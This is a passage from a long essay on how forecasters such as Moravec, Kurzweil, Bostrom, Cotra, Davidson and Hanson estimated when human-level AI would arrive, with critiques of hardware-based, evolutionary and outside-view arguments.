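Moravec expected AI to arrive later than the first computers powerful enough to run it. He thought that no one would tie up a 20-million-dollar supercomputer to produce one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones, so AI would have to wait until the hardware was cheap. He gave still later dates, which have not yet come, for machines that could do everything. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. In 1998 he compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess, and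 would take another half century to cover the highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that no one could foresee history beyond that point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also listed several routes to such intelligences, including networks of computers and their users, direct links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain, so an obstacle to programming would not block them all.

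Vinge took the uncertainty in Moravec's first step seriously. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, the hardware might be as much as ten billion times too weak, and Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might then never arrive.

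Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read and recognize speech, made the projections more precise. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, between 2020 and 2070. By *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he had settled on about 2029. He estimated the brain's power by counting its connections:

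100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16.

This is 200 times Moravec's figure for 1998, yet Kurzweil expected a 1,000-dollar computer to reach it by about 2019. Millidge's card appeared three years after that date, cost more, and falls short by a factor of 250. Even so, Kurzweil still expected people to merge with AI by 2045, according to *Slashdot's Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, from 2024.

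Kurzweil also admitted that computing power was not enough, in a passage John Searle quoted when he reviewed the 1999 book for The New York Review of Books. AI would also require "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence", which Kurzweil thought people would probably finish finding in a few more decades. He had based his hardware forecast on a long record of prices, but he had no comparable evidence for the forecast about formulas. For the sake of argument, Searle granted everything Kurzweil predicted about what computers would do. He objected only that running a program would not produce a real mind, as he had with the Chinese room.

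In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he treated hardware and software as separate problems. He estimated that human-level AI would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second and expected the fastest computers to pass the upper figure between 2015 and 2024, which they did. For the software, he expected researchers to use neuroscience to work out how the brain learns, then build a machine that learned its abilities from experience by similar rules. This requires less knowledge than programming the abilities directly, and less than Drexler's complete map of a brain.

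### Knowing what to run

McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing it, complained of wishful thinking about tiny computers, and called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He had already said, however, that he knew of no problem in AI that more processing power alone would make easy.

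Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, turned this into a general objection. His immediate target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used several comparisons with biology to arrive at a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the date depends on three things, and one can write his point as a condition. Human-level AI becomes possible at the first time t when

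C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

C(t) is the computing power available at time t, K(t) is what people know about building minds, and R is the computing power they need, given that knowledge. Moravec had good data on C but none on K, and he replaced R with a constant, the computing power of the brain. But R may be extremely high for people who know little, and well below the brain's power for people who know a great deal.

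Yudkowsky compared the method to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw about 20 watts, the power the brain runs on. No one would make that prediction, because computers and brains use energy differently, and Yudkowsky's point was that they also use computation differently. The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, who based his estimate on programs that did part of the retina's job, and not simply on what the brain consumes. The objection applies better to what he said about the rest of the brain.

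The essay is also unfair about the date. It is largely a dialogue, in which an imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano replied by quoting the book, where Moravec gives 2010 only for the $10 million supercomputer. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern similarly noted that in the 1998 paper Moravec had not said how long it would take to turn cheap computing into intelligent systems, only that serious research could not start without it.

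Carl Shulman, who also studies AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He cited experiments that ran old and new software on old and new computers, in which hardware tended to account for more of the progress. He added that much of the new software existed because researchers had machines that could run it. He concluded that forecasters should consider computing, labour and time, but give computing the most attention.

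Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist, was not persuaded. She argued that a constant number of researchers still produces new ideas every year, and that no realistic amount of computing would make a 1960s chatbot as good as a modern language model. Mark Xu suggested that the two positions could be reconciled if more computing improves each method only within a certain range, and new ideas are valuable mainly because they extend that range.

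Christiano's chess figures fit this. Better software made the 1995 level of play about 50 times easier to reach, and better hardware made it much more than 1,000 times easier. Software matters far more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs could not have reached it on any computer. The price curve therefore shows when there would be enough computing power for a new idea to work, but researchers still have to come up with the idea.

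Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in a separate post. He used the biological estimates to set rough bounds on when AI would arrive rather than to pinpoint the date. If researchers find a method that needs less computing, AI will arrive earlier than estimated. This use of the estimates is more defensible, but it still assumes that some known method would work with enough computing power.

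### How both routes look in 2026

Moravec gave a rare interview in 2026, at 77. According to *Huxiu's 汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), an account on a Chinese technology site, he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted and will not take much longer. He admitted one important mistake, which was expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions. He had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data, or that they would be able to pass the Turing test so soon.

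Millidge was surprised by how little Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* about neural networks, which were attracting much interest at the time. If AI were going to come from something like an expert system, there would be little reason to think it needed as much computing as a brain. By 1998 Moravec had come closer to what happened. He wrote that large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from huge sets of examples, and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot. But as Millidge notes, Moravec expected robots, including humanoid ones, to become far more common than they had by 2025.

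The hardware forecast has therefore held up well, and progress in AI followed cheap computing, after a delay that Moravec could not have calculated. This is better evidence that computing power was necessary than that it was sufficient. No one in 1988 could have inferred from price data, however good, that training would work.

Brain copying is much further behind. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, the year Drexler's book came out. Decades later, researchers still could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it, partly because a wiring diagram does not record how strong each connection is or how it changes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A year later the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse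 brain, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 1.5 million times the volume of that sample.

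## Does evolution show that intelligence can be built?

Even if nobody ever copies a brain, the fact that brains exist is evidence about whether people can build intelligent machines. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and the problem can't be harder than one that a blind process solved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, cite a version of this argument from the philosopher David Chalmers:

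1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore people can probably build human-level AI before long.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first step. The second step claims both that people can build intelligence and that they can do so soon. Evolution is good evidence that people can build it, but poor evidence about when they will.

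### Lizards, birds and aeroplanes

In 1962 Good used evolution to judge which part of the problem was hard. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the young Newton's only a small percentage more than that. Good was treating the time each part took to evolve as a guide to how hard it would be to engineer. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem also argued from blind evolution in 1964, according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*.

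Moravec went further in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He wrote that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task", and that we shouldn't expect to find devices in nature that are too difficult for human technology. He reasoned that evolution and engineers face the same combinatorial explosion, and that both get round it by making small assemblies first and combining them into larger ones. But the claim about nature is too strong, because in 1978 nobody could build a housefly, or even a bacterium, from raw chemicals.

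Drexler argued similarly that his molecular machines must be possible because living cells are full of them. The argument from evolution also persuades people who doubt particular forecasts. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, criticizes one estimate of how much computation evolution used, but accepts that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people.

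The evolution of human intelligence is strong evidence against the claim that human-level AI is impossible, because it shows that at least one arrangement of ordinary matter is intelligent. It is also evidence that nobody has to formalise intelligence before building it, since natural selection produced it without any theory. Penrose could answer that brains use physical processes that no computer can simulate. In that case, engineers would have to build a different kind of machine.

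The argument is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. But people had always been able to watch birds, so knowing that flight was possible didn't tell them when they would achieve it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers the objection that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers could not expect to succeed soon after their engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of a bird's muscles. Engineers did succeed soon after that, so anyone trying to predict the date would have needed to study engines.

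The existence of a solution also doesn't show that current methods will find it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note in McCarthy's computer files at Stanford, argues against Moravec that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Shulman and Bostrom make the related point that inferring what engineers will soon do from what evolution did requires evidence that engineers are good at such problems. That evidence has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and someone with enough of it wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

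### The cost of running evolution again

Engineers who knew nothing about intelligence could in principle rerun evolution on a computer, so the cost of doing this is an upper limit on the difficulty. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six estimates, the evolution anchor, counts everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^16 seconds of evolution and an average population of 10^21 animals, each performing 10^4 operations per second, roughly as many as a nematode worm:

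10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations.

Nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them. By her figures, they did slightly more computing than even the seven billion people alive in 2020, and for most of prehistory there were far fewer people.

AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 operations in training, the most of any program in 2019. That equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Cotra took this as a sign that engineers can be much more efficient than natural selection. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough using the methods of 2020.

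Shulman and Bostrom explain why engineers might need less computation than evolution did. Natural selection was not a search for intelligence. Much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Large brains also use a lot of energy, so a cleverer animal did not always leave more offspring. They thought that engineers might reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but could not tell which.

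Sempere, by contrast, gives a reason why rerunning evolution might take more computation. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun would have to simulate a world as well as the animals in it. The extra computation would be negligible if something like the video game Minecraft is detailed enough, but it might be enormous if the simulation needs a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

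Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected rival estimates and added two of their own, which start from the energy that the Earth has received from the sun:

| What the estimate counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Solar energy, converted into computing as efficiently as the human body does it | 2 × 10^40 |
| Solar energy, converted as efficiently as the brain does it | 6 × 10^40 |
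| Activity of all nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Solar energy, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
| A molecular simulation of the whole Earth | 10^60 |

The highest figure is about 5 × 10^19 times the lowest. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the range in the table corresponds to about 130 years of progress. Even the lowest figure is an upper bound, since a better method could need far less computation.

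The evolution anchor had little influence on Cotra's own forecast, where she gave it a weight of 10%. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), keeping only a middle estimate, based on the human brain, barely changes her result.

### The planets where it failed

Most of these estimates count only what happened on Earth, which is reasonable if intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that people can't infer that it does from the fact that they themselves evolved. The reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some observations are possible only if certain things have already happened. In this case, planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody on them to observe the failure.

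Suppose that there are 10^20 planets with life, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start:

- **Easy:** intelligence evolves on one such planet in two, so about 5 × 10^19 planets have observers.
- **Hard:** it evolves on one in ten billion, so about 10^10 planets have observers.

An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligence there would have excellent evidence for the easy hypothesis, which makes that discovery five billion times as likely as the other hypothesis does. But people did not pick Earth at random. Under both hypotheses, observers exist somewhere, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

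What people should conclude depends on the rule they use for reasoning about their own existence. There are two leading candidates.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Every member of this class would find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this observation has a probability of 1 on either hypothesis, and the odds between easy and hard stay at 1 to 1. The odds stay even only because there are so many planets. If Earth were the only planet with life, the hard hypothesis would make it very unlikely that anyone existed, and under SSA our existence would be strong evidence against it.

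The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In practice, they multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in their situation. If every inhabited planet has about the same number, the odds of easy to hard become

(1/2 × 5 × 10^19) : (1/2 × 10^10) = 5,000,000,000 : 1.

SIA therefore gives the same answer as the astronomer's random choice, and makes the evolutionary argument look secure. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, it does so with almost no evidence from biology, and it could outweigh even very strong evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. It also has the awkward consequence that anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. But even SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves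 as easily as possible, because if intelligence always arose quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no sign of aliens.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. If the hard hypothesis is true, someone who reran evolution should expect it to fail on about ten billion planets for each success. That could raise Cotra's figure from 10^41 operations to as many as 10^51. The objection does not make AI impossible, since one success proves that intelligence can arise. It also does not affect plans to copy a brain, because engineers can study the brain without repeating the luck that produced it.

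### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom's partial reply works even under SSA. The selection effect guarantees that everything human intelligence required happened at least once, among our own ancestors, but not that any of it happened twice. In their example, echolocation exists either on every planet with observers or on only 1% of them. Human ancestors did not need it, so finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 100.

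The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

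In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) gave anatomical evidence that these abilities evolved separately. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet, and its optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so it has no blind spot. Birds generalize from examples using parts of the forebrain quite different from the cortex mammals use. The economist Brad DeLong quotes more recent research that reaches a similar conclusion, including the remark that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Moravec also suggested, less carefully, that giant squid might be as clever as whales, although hardly anyone had ever observed a living one.

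These animals are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence that it can get from there to human-level intelligence without such luck. An octopus's brain may work by methods that could never reach human level, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. All the animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom write that nervous systems evolved only once. The ancestor may also have passed on less obvious advantages. For example, eyes developed separately in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins already present in the common ancestor.

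Nothing with fully human abilities has evolved twice. People may themselves be the reason, since they wiped out the other hominids and left no room for another technological species. Shulman and Bostrom therefore turn to the timing of evolution, using a model from the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is roughly

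(t/T)^n.

Human intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and Earth would stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If intelligence requires seven improbable steps and appears while Earth is habitable, the chance that it appears this early is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about a fifth, so Earth's timing would not be surprising. With a hundred steps, the chance is about three in ten billion. Human evolution is therefore unlikely to have depended on a long series of lucky accidents. The model also implies that probably no more than one such step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. This gives some support to Good's view that the last part of the path to human intelligence was short.

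The timing of evolutionary steps does not show how improbable any one of them was, because on planets where intelligence evolves, an almost hopeless step takes about as long as a merely unlikely one. The hard hypothesis could still be true if nearly all the luck was in one or two steps. This would matter less to engineers if those steps came before the first nervous systems, because building a computer does not require recreating the living cell.

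### Bodies and cultures

Sceptics also object that evolution produced organisms, not programs. A human brain develops in a body that gets hungry and hurt, among people who teach it to speak, and Dreyfus thought that everyday understanding depends on this kind of life. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, accepts that no individual starting from scratch could have produced humanity's intellectual achievements. If so, evolution's example of intelligence is a whole society of embodied people. The essay still argues that engineers need not copy most of this, because human brains evolved to keep bodies alive and handle social life, and many of their limits come from biological constraints such as the size of the birth canal.

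Moravec largely agreed with the sceptics that intelligence needs a body. Plants, sponges and clams, which stay in one place, never became clever, but octopuses and squid, which are molluscs like clams but move about, did. He concluded that mobile robots were the most likely route to common sense. In one of his examples, a robot on its way to fetch a cup miscounts the doors and heads into a stairwell. A program that watches for drops then takes control, and the robot abandons its errand and backs away. An onlooker would think it was frightened. Moravec called this convergent evolution, with the robot as a third case alongside vertebrates and molluscs. He therefore saw the need for a body as a reason to build robots rather than as evidence that machines can't be intelligent.

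The role of culture is harder to assess from animals. The octopus, which Moravec called reclusive, shows only that a fairly solitary animal can become moderately clever. Good expected to raise his machine like a baby, with demonstrations, rewards and conversation. Language models instead get much of their culture from written text. Cotra estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of experience at normal reading speed. No animal has learned about the world from text alone, so evolution provides no example of a mind formed this way.

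## When does difficulty count as evidence about the date?

People who say that AI is hard may have any of three things in mind:

- Researchers have tried for decades without success.
- Experts have found the work harder than they expected.
- Nobody can say how to do it.

All of these were true in the 1980s. But an observation is evidence for a late date only if it is more likely when AI is far away than when it is near.

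### Thirty years without success

Suppose that in 1956, when the field held its founding workshop at Dartmouth College, a forecaster wrote down probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. By 1986 it has not arrived, which rules out the first period. The forecaster divides the other two probabilities by 0.6, their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

| Human-level AI arrives | Probability in 1956 | Probability in 1986 |
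|---|---|---|
| By 1986 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Between 1986 and 2031 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Later or never | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The chance of success by 2031 has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, but the chance of success in the 45 years from 1986 to 2031 has risen from 0.3 to 0.5. A critic would be right to say that the failure made AI by 2031 less likely, and a transhumanist would be right to say that those 45 years now looked more promising than they had in 1956.

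AI has not become more distant for this forecaster either. If the 0.3 for the middle period is spread evenly over its 45 years, a third of it falls before 2001. So in 1956 the forecaster gave AI a 0.5 chance of success within 45 years, and in 1986 the forecaster still does.

The size of the update depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who had given 0.6 to the first thirty years and only 0.05 to the next 45 would have to lower their probability of success by 2031 from 0.65 to about 0.13. Someone who had given 0.05 to the first period and 0.3 to the second would lower it only from 0.35 to 0.32. Thirty years of failure was therefore strong evidence against the expectations of people like Simon, who had predicted quick success, but much weaker evidence against the view of McCarthy, who had thought from the start that AI was likely to be hard.

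### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for people who have no idea what probabilities to start with. Applied to AI, it assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success within the next m years is

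m/(n + m + 1).

After thirty failed years, the rule gives a probability of success of 1/32, or about 3%, for the next year and 20/51, or about 39%, for the next twenty. The probability reaches 50% after 31 more years, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the time already spent.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to the 64 years up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of success by 2036. He defined success as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He thought 20% was too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each month counts as an attempt, instead of each year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

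Davidson therefore replaced the initial chance of 1/2 with a smaller one, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success within the next m years becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an initial chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based this on rough comparisons with other ambitious projects, including eleven scientific and technical advances that had taken a median of 75 years. Applied to the 1980s, his formula gives these results:

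| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 20 years, in 1956 | Chance within 20 years, in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 39% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/1000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Thirty years of failure changes the forecast enormously under Laplace's assumption, but only because the initial forecast was absurd, and it changes the forecast little under Davidson's assumptions. Davidson likewise concluded that failure up to 2020 was not strong evidence against AI by 2036, and that anyone who put the chance below about 5% had to be relying mainly on an initial belief that AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

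His own estimate for 2036 was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The range partly reflects different definitions of an attempt. Under his central assumptions, the probability is 4% if attempts are measured in calendar years, 8% if measured in the work of individual researchers, and 15% if measured in increases in computing power. The last two figures are higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow quickly, which would mean more attempts before 2036. Moravec had reasoned similarly when he said that decades of work on feeble computers proved little.

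The model leaves out evidence about how close researchers are or how quickly they are getting closer. Davidson acknowledged this and said it made his estimates for the next few years too high, since the best programs of the time were far from human level. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, made the more basic objection that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", so giving that trial a probability was useless. Davidson had tried other models, in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two, because they assumed nothing about how many steps remained.

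That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the model can't settle much. Dreyfus and Moravec had offered different reasons why programs kept failing, and the model produces the same result whichever of them was right.

### Harder than expected

Many AI researchers become more pessimistic as they get older. Schank, for example, stopped expecting machines with human-like intelligence even in his grandson's lifetime. Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, says such veterans usually think that AI needs a great many small innovations, and that experience has given them a rough idea of how quickly these arrive and how many are still missing.

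Hanson tried to quantify this view. He reports in *AI Progress Estimate* that from 2012 to 2017 he asked roughly fifteen experts how far their subfields had come in the previous twenty years, as a share of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability. He asked about each subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that nobody would pick an area because it had since done well.

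The typical answer was that a subfield had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as scheduling, were already better than people twenty years earlier. At the typical rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

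A larger survey gave a very different result. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, from a research group that studies AI forecasting, compares Hanson's answers with those of 107 machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016:

| Who answered | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 36 |
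| Those with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| Those with less than 10 years | 24 |

More experienced researchers' answers thus implied much later dates. They may have had a more realistic view of the work. But 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress in their subfield was speeding up, and if they were right, the veterans' averages included slow decades that no longer reflected the current rate. The survey provides little evidence about which explanation is right, since only eight respondents had twenty years' experience.

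The calculation also assumes that progress is linear. If something doubles every two years and has reached 5% of its target, it will get there in less than nine more years, however long the first 5% took. The computation available to AI researchers did grow this way, rising roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson began asking, so "the current rate of progress" was the rate achieved with that much growth. If the same growth continued from AlphaStar's 10^23 operations in 2019, the largest programs would use as much computation as Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution after about 120 years, a third of the way through Hanson's 372. Physical limits might stop the growth before then. But someone who thinks AI needs another 250 years of such growth beyond that point has to explain why it needs vastly more computation than evolution did.

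Researchers' disappointment may also reflect their original expectations more than how far away AI is. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared published forecasts and found that people working specifically on general AI predicted it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. One explanation is that people who expect a problem to be easy are more likely to choose it as a career. If so, most of them will find it harder than they expected whether the solution is thirty years away or three hundred, and their disappointment is mainly a reason to correct for their initial optimism.

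Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that when AI researchers stressed how laborious their work was, they were estimating how long AI would take with current methods. He asked how many years passed before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because once a task becomes easy, they move on to another.

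Slow progress is still good evidence that a job will finish late if people know what the job involves and can measure how much of it is left. Lenat had estimated how many rules Cyc would need, and when the project passed that number without achieving common sense, anyone relying on hand-written knowledge had reason to expect a long wait. Schank had similar evidence about his own story-reading programs. Neither man could measure how much work remained for methods that nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

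### Nobody can say how

Yudkowsky's essay contains the most direct argument against concluding that AI is far off because no one yet knows how to build it. The essay is mostly about why people should not wait for an unmistakable sign that AI is near. Grace (2021) restates its central claim as the view that no development will make it clear to everyone that worrying about AI has become socially acceptable.

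Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he ran the first one three years later. Yudkowsky thought "I don't see how to do the thing" feels much the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. He has long argued that mystery is a fact about the puzzled person, not about the thing that puzzles them. Breakthroughs also depend on what the best-informed people know. Three months before the chain reaction, Fermi knew how to produce one, but most other physicists had no idea it was close.

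The lack of a method for building AI is stronger evidence that AI is far off if a method would normally become visible many years in advance. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody can say how to build AI if it is fifty years away, and a 50% chance if it is five years away. Someone who had thought the two dates equally likely should then favour the later one by about two to one. If the second figure is 95% instead, the lack of a method is almost no evidence for the later date.

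Yudkowsky's examples support the higher figure, but he chose them because they were surprises. Drexler's example of Moon rockets supports the lower one, because engineers understood the necessary science decades in advance. Also, in most years when nobody knows how to do something, nobody does it within the next two years. Yudkowsky conceded that many people had said flight was decades away when it was, but he denied that they could tell this from how difficult it seemed.

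One reader, in the online discussion of the essay, compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need twenty more. This is correct if the player knows how many sides the die has. Nobody knows the equivalent number for AI, so each failure is some evidence that the number is larger and the wait longer. The comparison explains why AI can still look distant just before it arrives, but it doesn't show that past failures are irrelevant to the date.

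Hanson used the same ignorance to argue for a later date. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that nobody has a good idea of how many remain. If so, researchers are more likely to be somewhere in the middle than five years from the end. This is a good argument against confidence in any particular early date, but a weaker argument for a late one, because researchers could be halfway through the steps without being halfway through the years, especially if the steps are getting faster. Language models did not change Hanson's view much. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written after GPT-3, he still expected that human-level AI "probably won't be here until 2150".

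McCarthy's range of five to 500 years shows why we can't infer a particular date from ignorance alone. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance that AI arrives within 50 years is about 9%. If every doubling of the waiting time is equally likely, so that five to ten years is as probable as 50 to 100, the chance is 50%. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, and McCarthy's answer is consistent with either.

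In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He later regretted this reasoning. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he wrote that he had thought he was being radically uncertain, but that in practice he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and had treated the lack of proof as a reason to expect that things would stay the same.

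He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had not foreseen how the progress would happen. Yudkowsky had seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but the progress came from making neural networks larger. Yudkowsky was right not to rule out early dates, but his argument gave no way to pick the correct one.

Sometimes experts had theoretical grounds for expecting slow progress. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, replied to Aaronson that in 2010 people in the field thought they understood that theory reasonably well. The theory suggested that the progress made since then should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. If the theory had been right, it would have been much better evidence for a late date than not knowing what to try. Belkin concluded that researchers had greatly overestimated both their understanding of learning and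 the complexity of human intelligence.

### Chess and the AI effect

Both sides had ways to discount evidence against their view. Sceptics often stopped regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who doubted that AI was near, did this with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, and now realized that it didn't.

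AI enthusiasts complain that this moves the goalposts. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than most sceptics did, but he thought they had a point. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. People learned something about AI from Deep Blue, but they learned more about chess, because its methods were of little use for anything else. AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, relied on fairly general learning techniques, so he took its success as evidence that such techniques would work on other problems too.

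Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was therefore reasonable. Such a change of mind becomes a mistake when people repeat it after every success without looking at the method. If they remove each solved problem from the list of things that require intelligence, only unsolved problems will remain, and AI will seem to have made no progress however much it has made. Schank quickly decided that his colleague's speech recognizer was not AI, but he at least gave a reason that later events could test.

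### EURISKO

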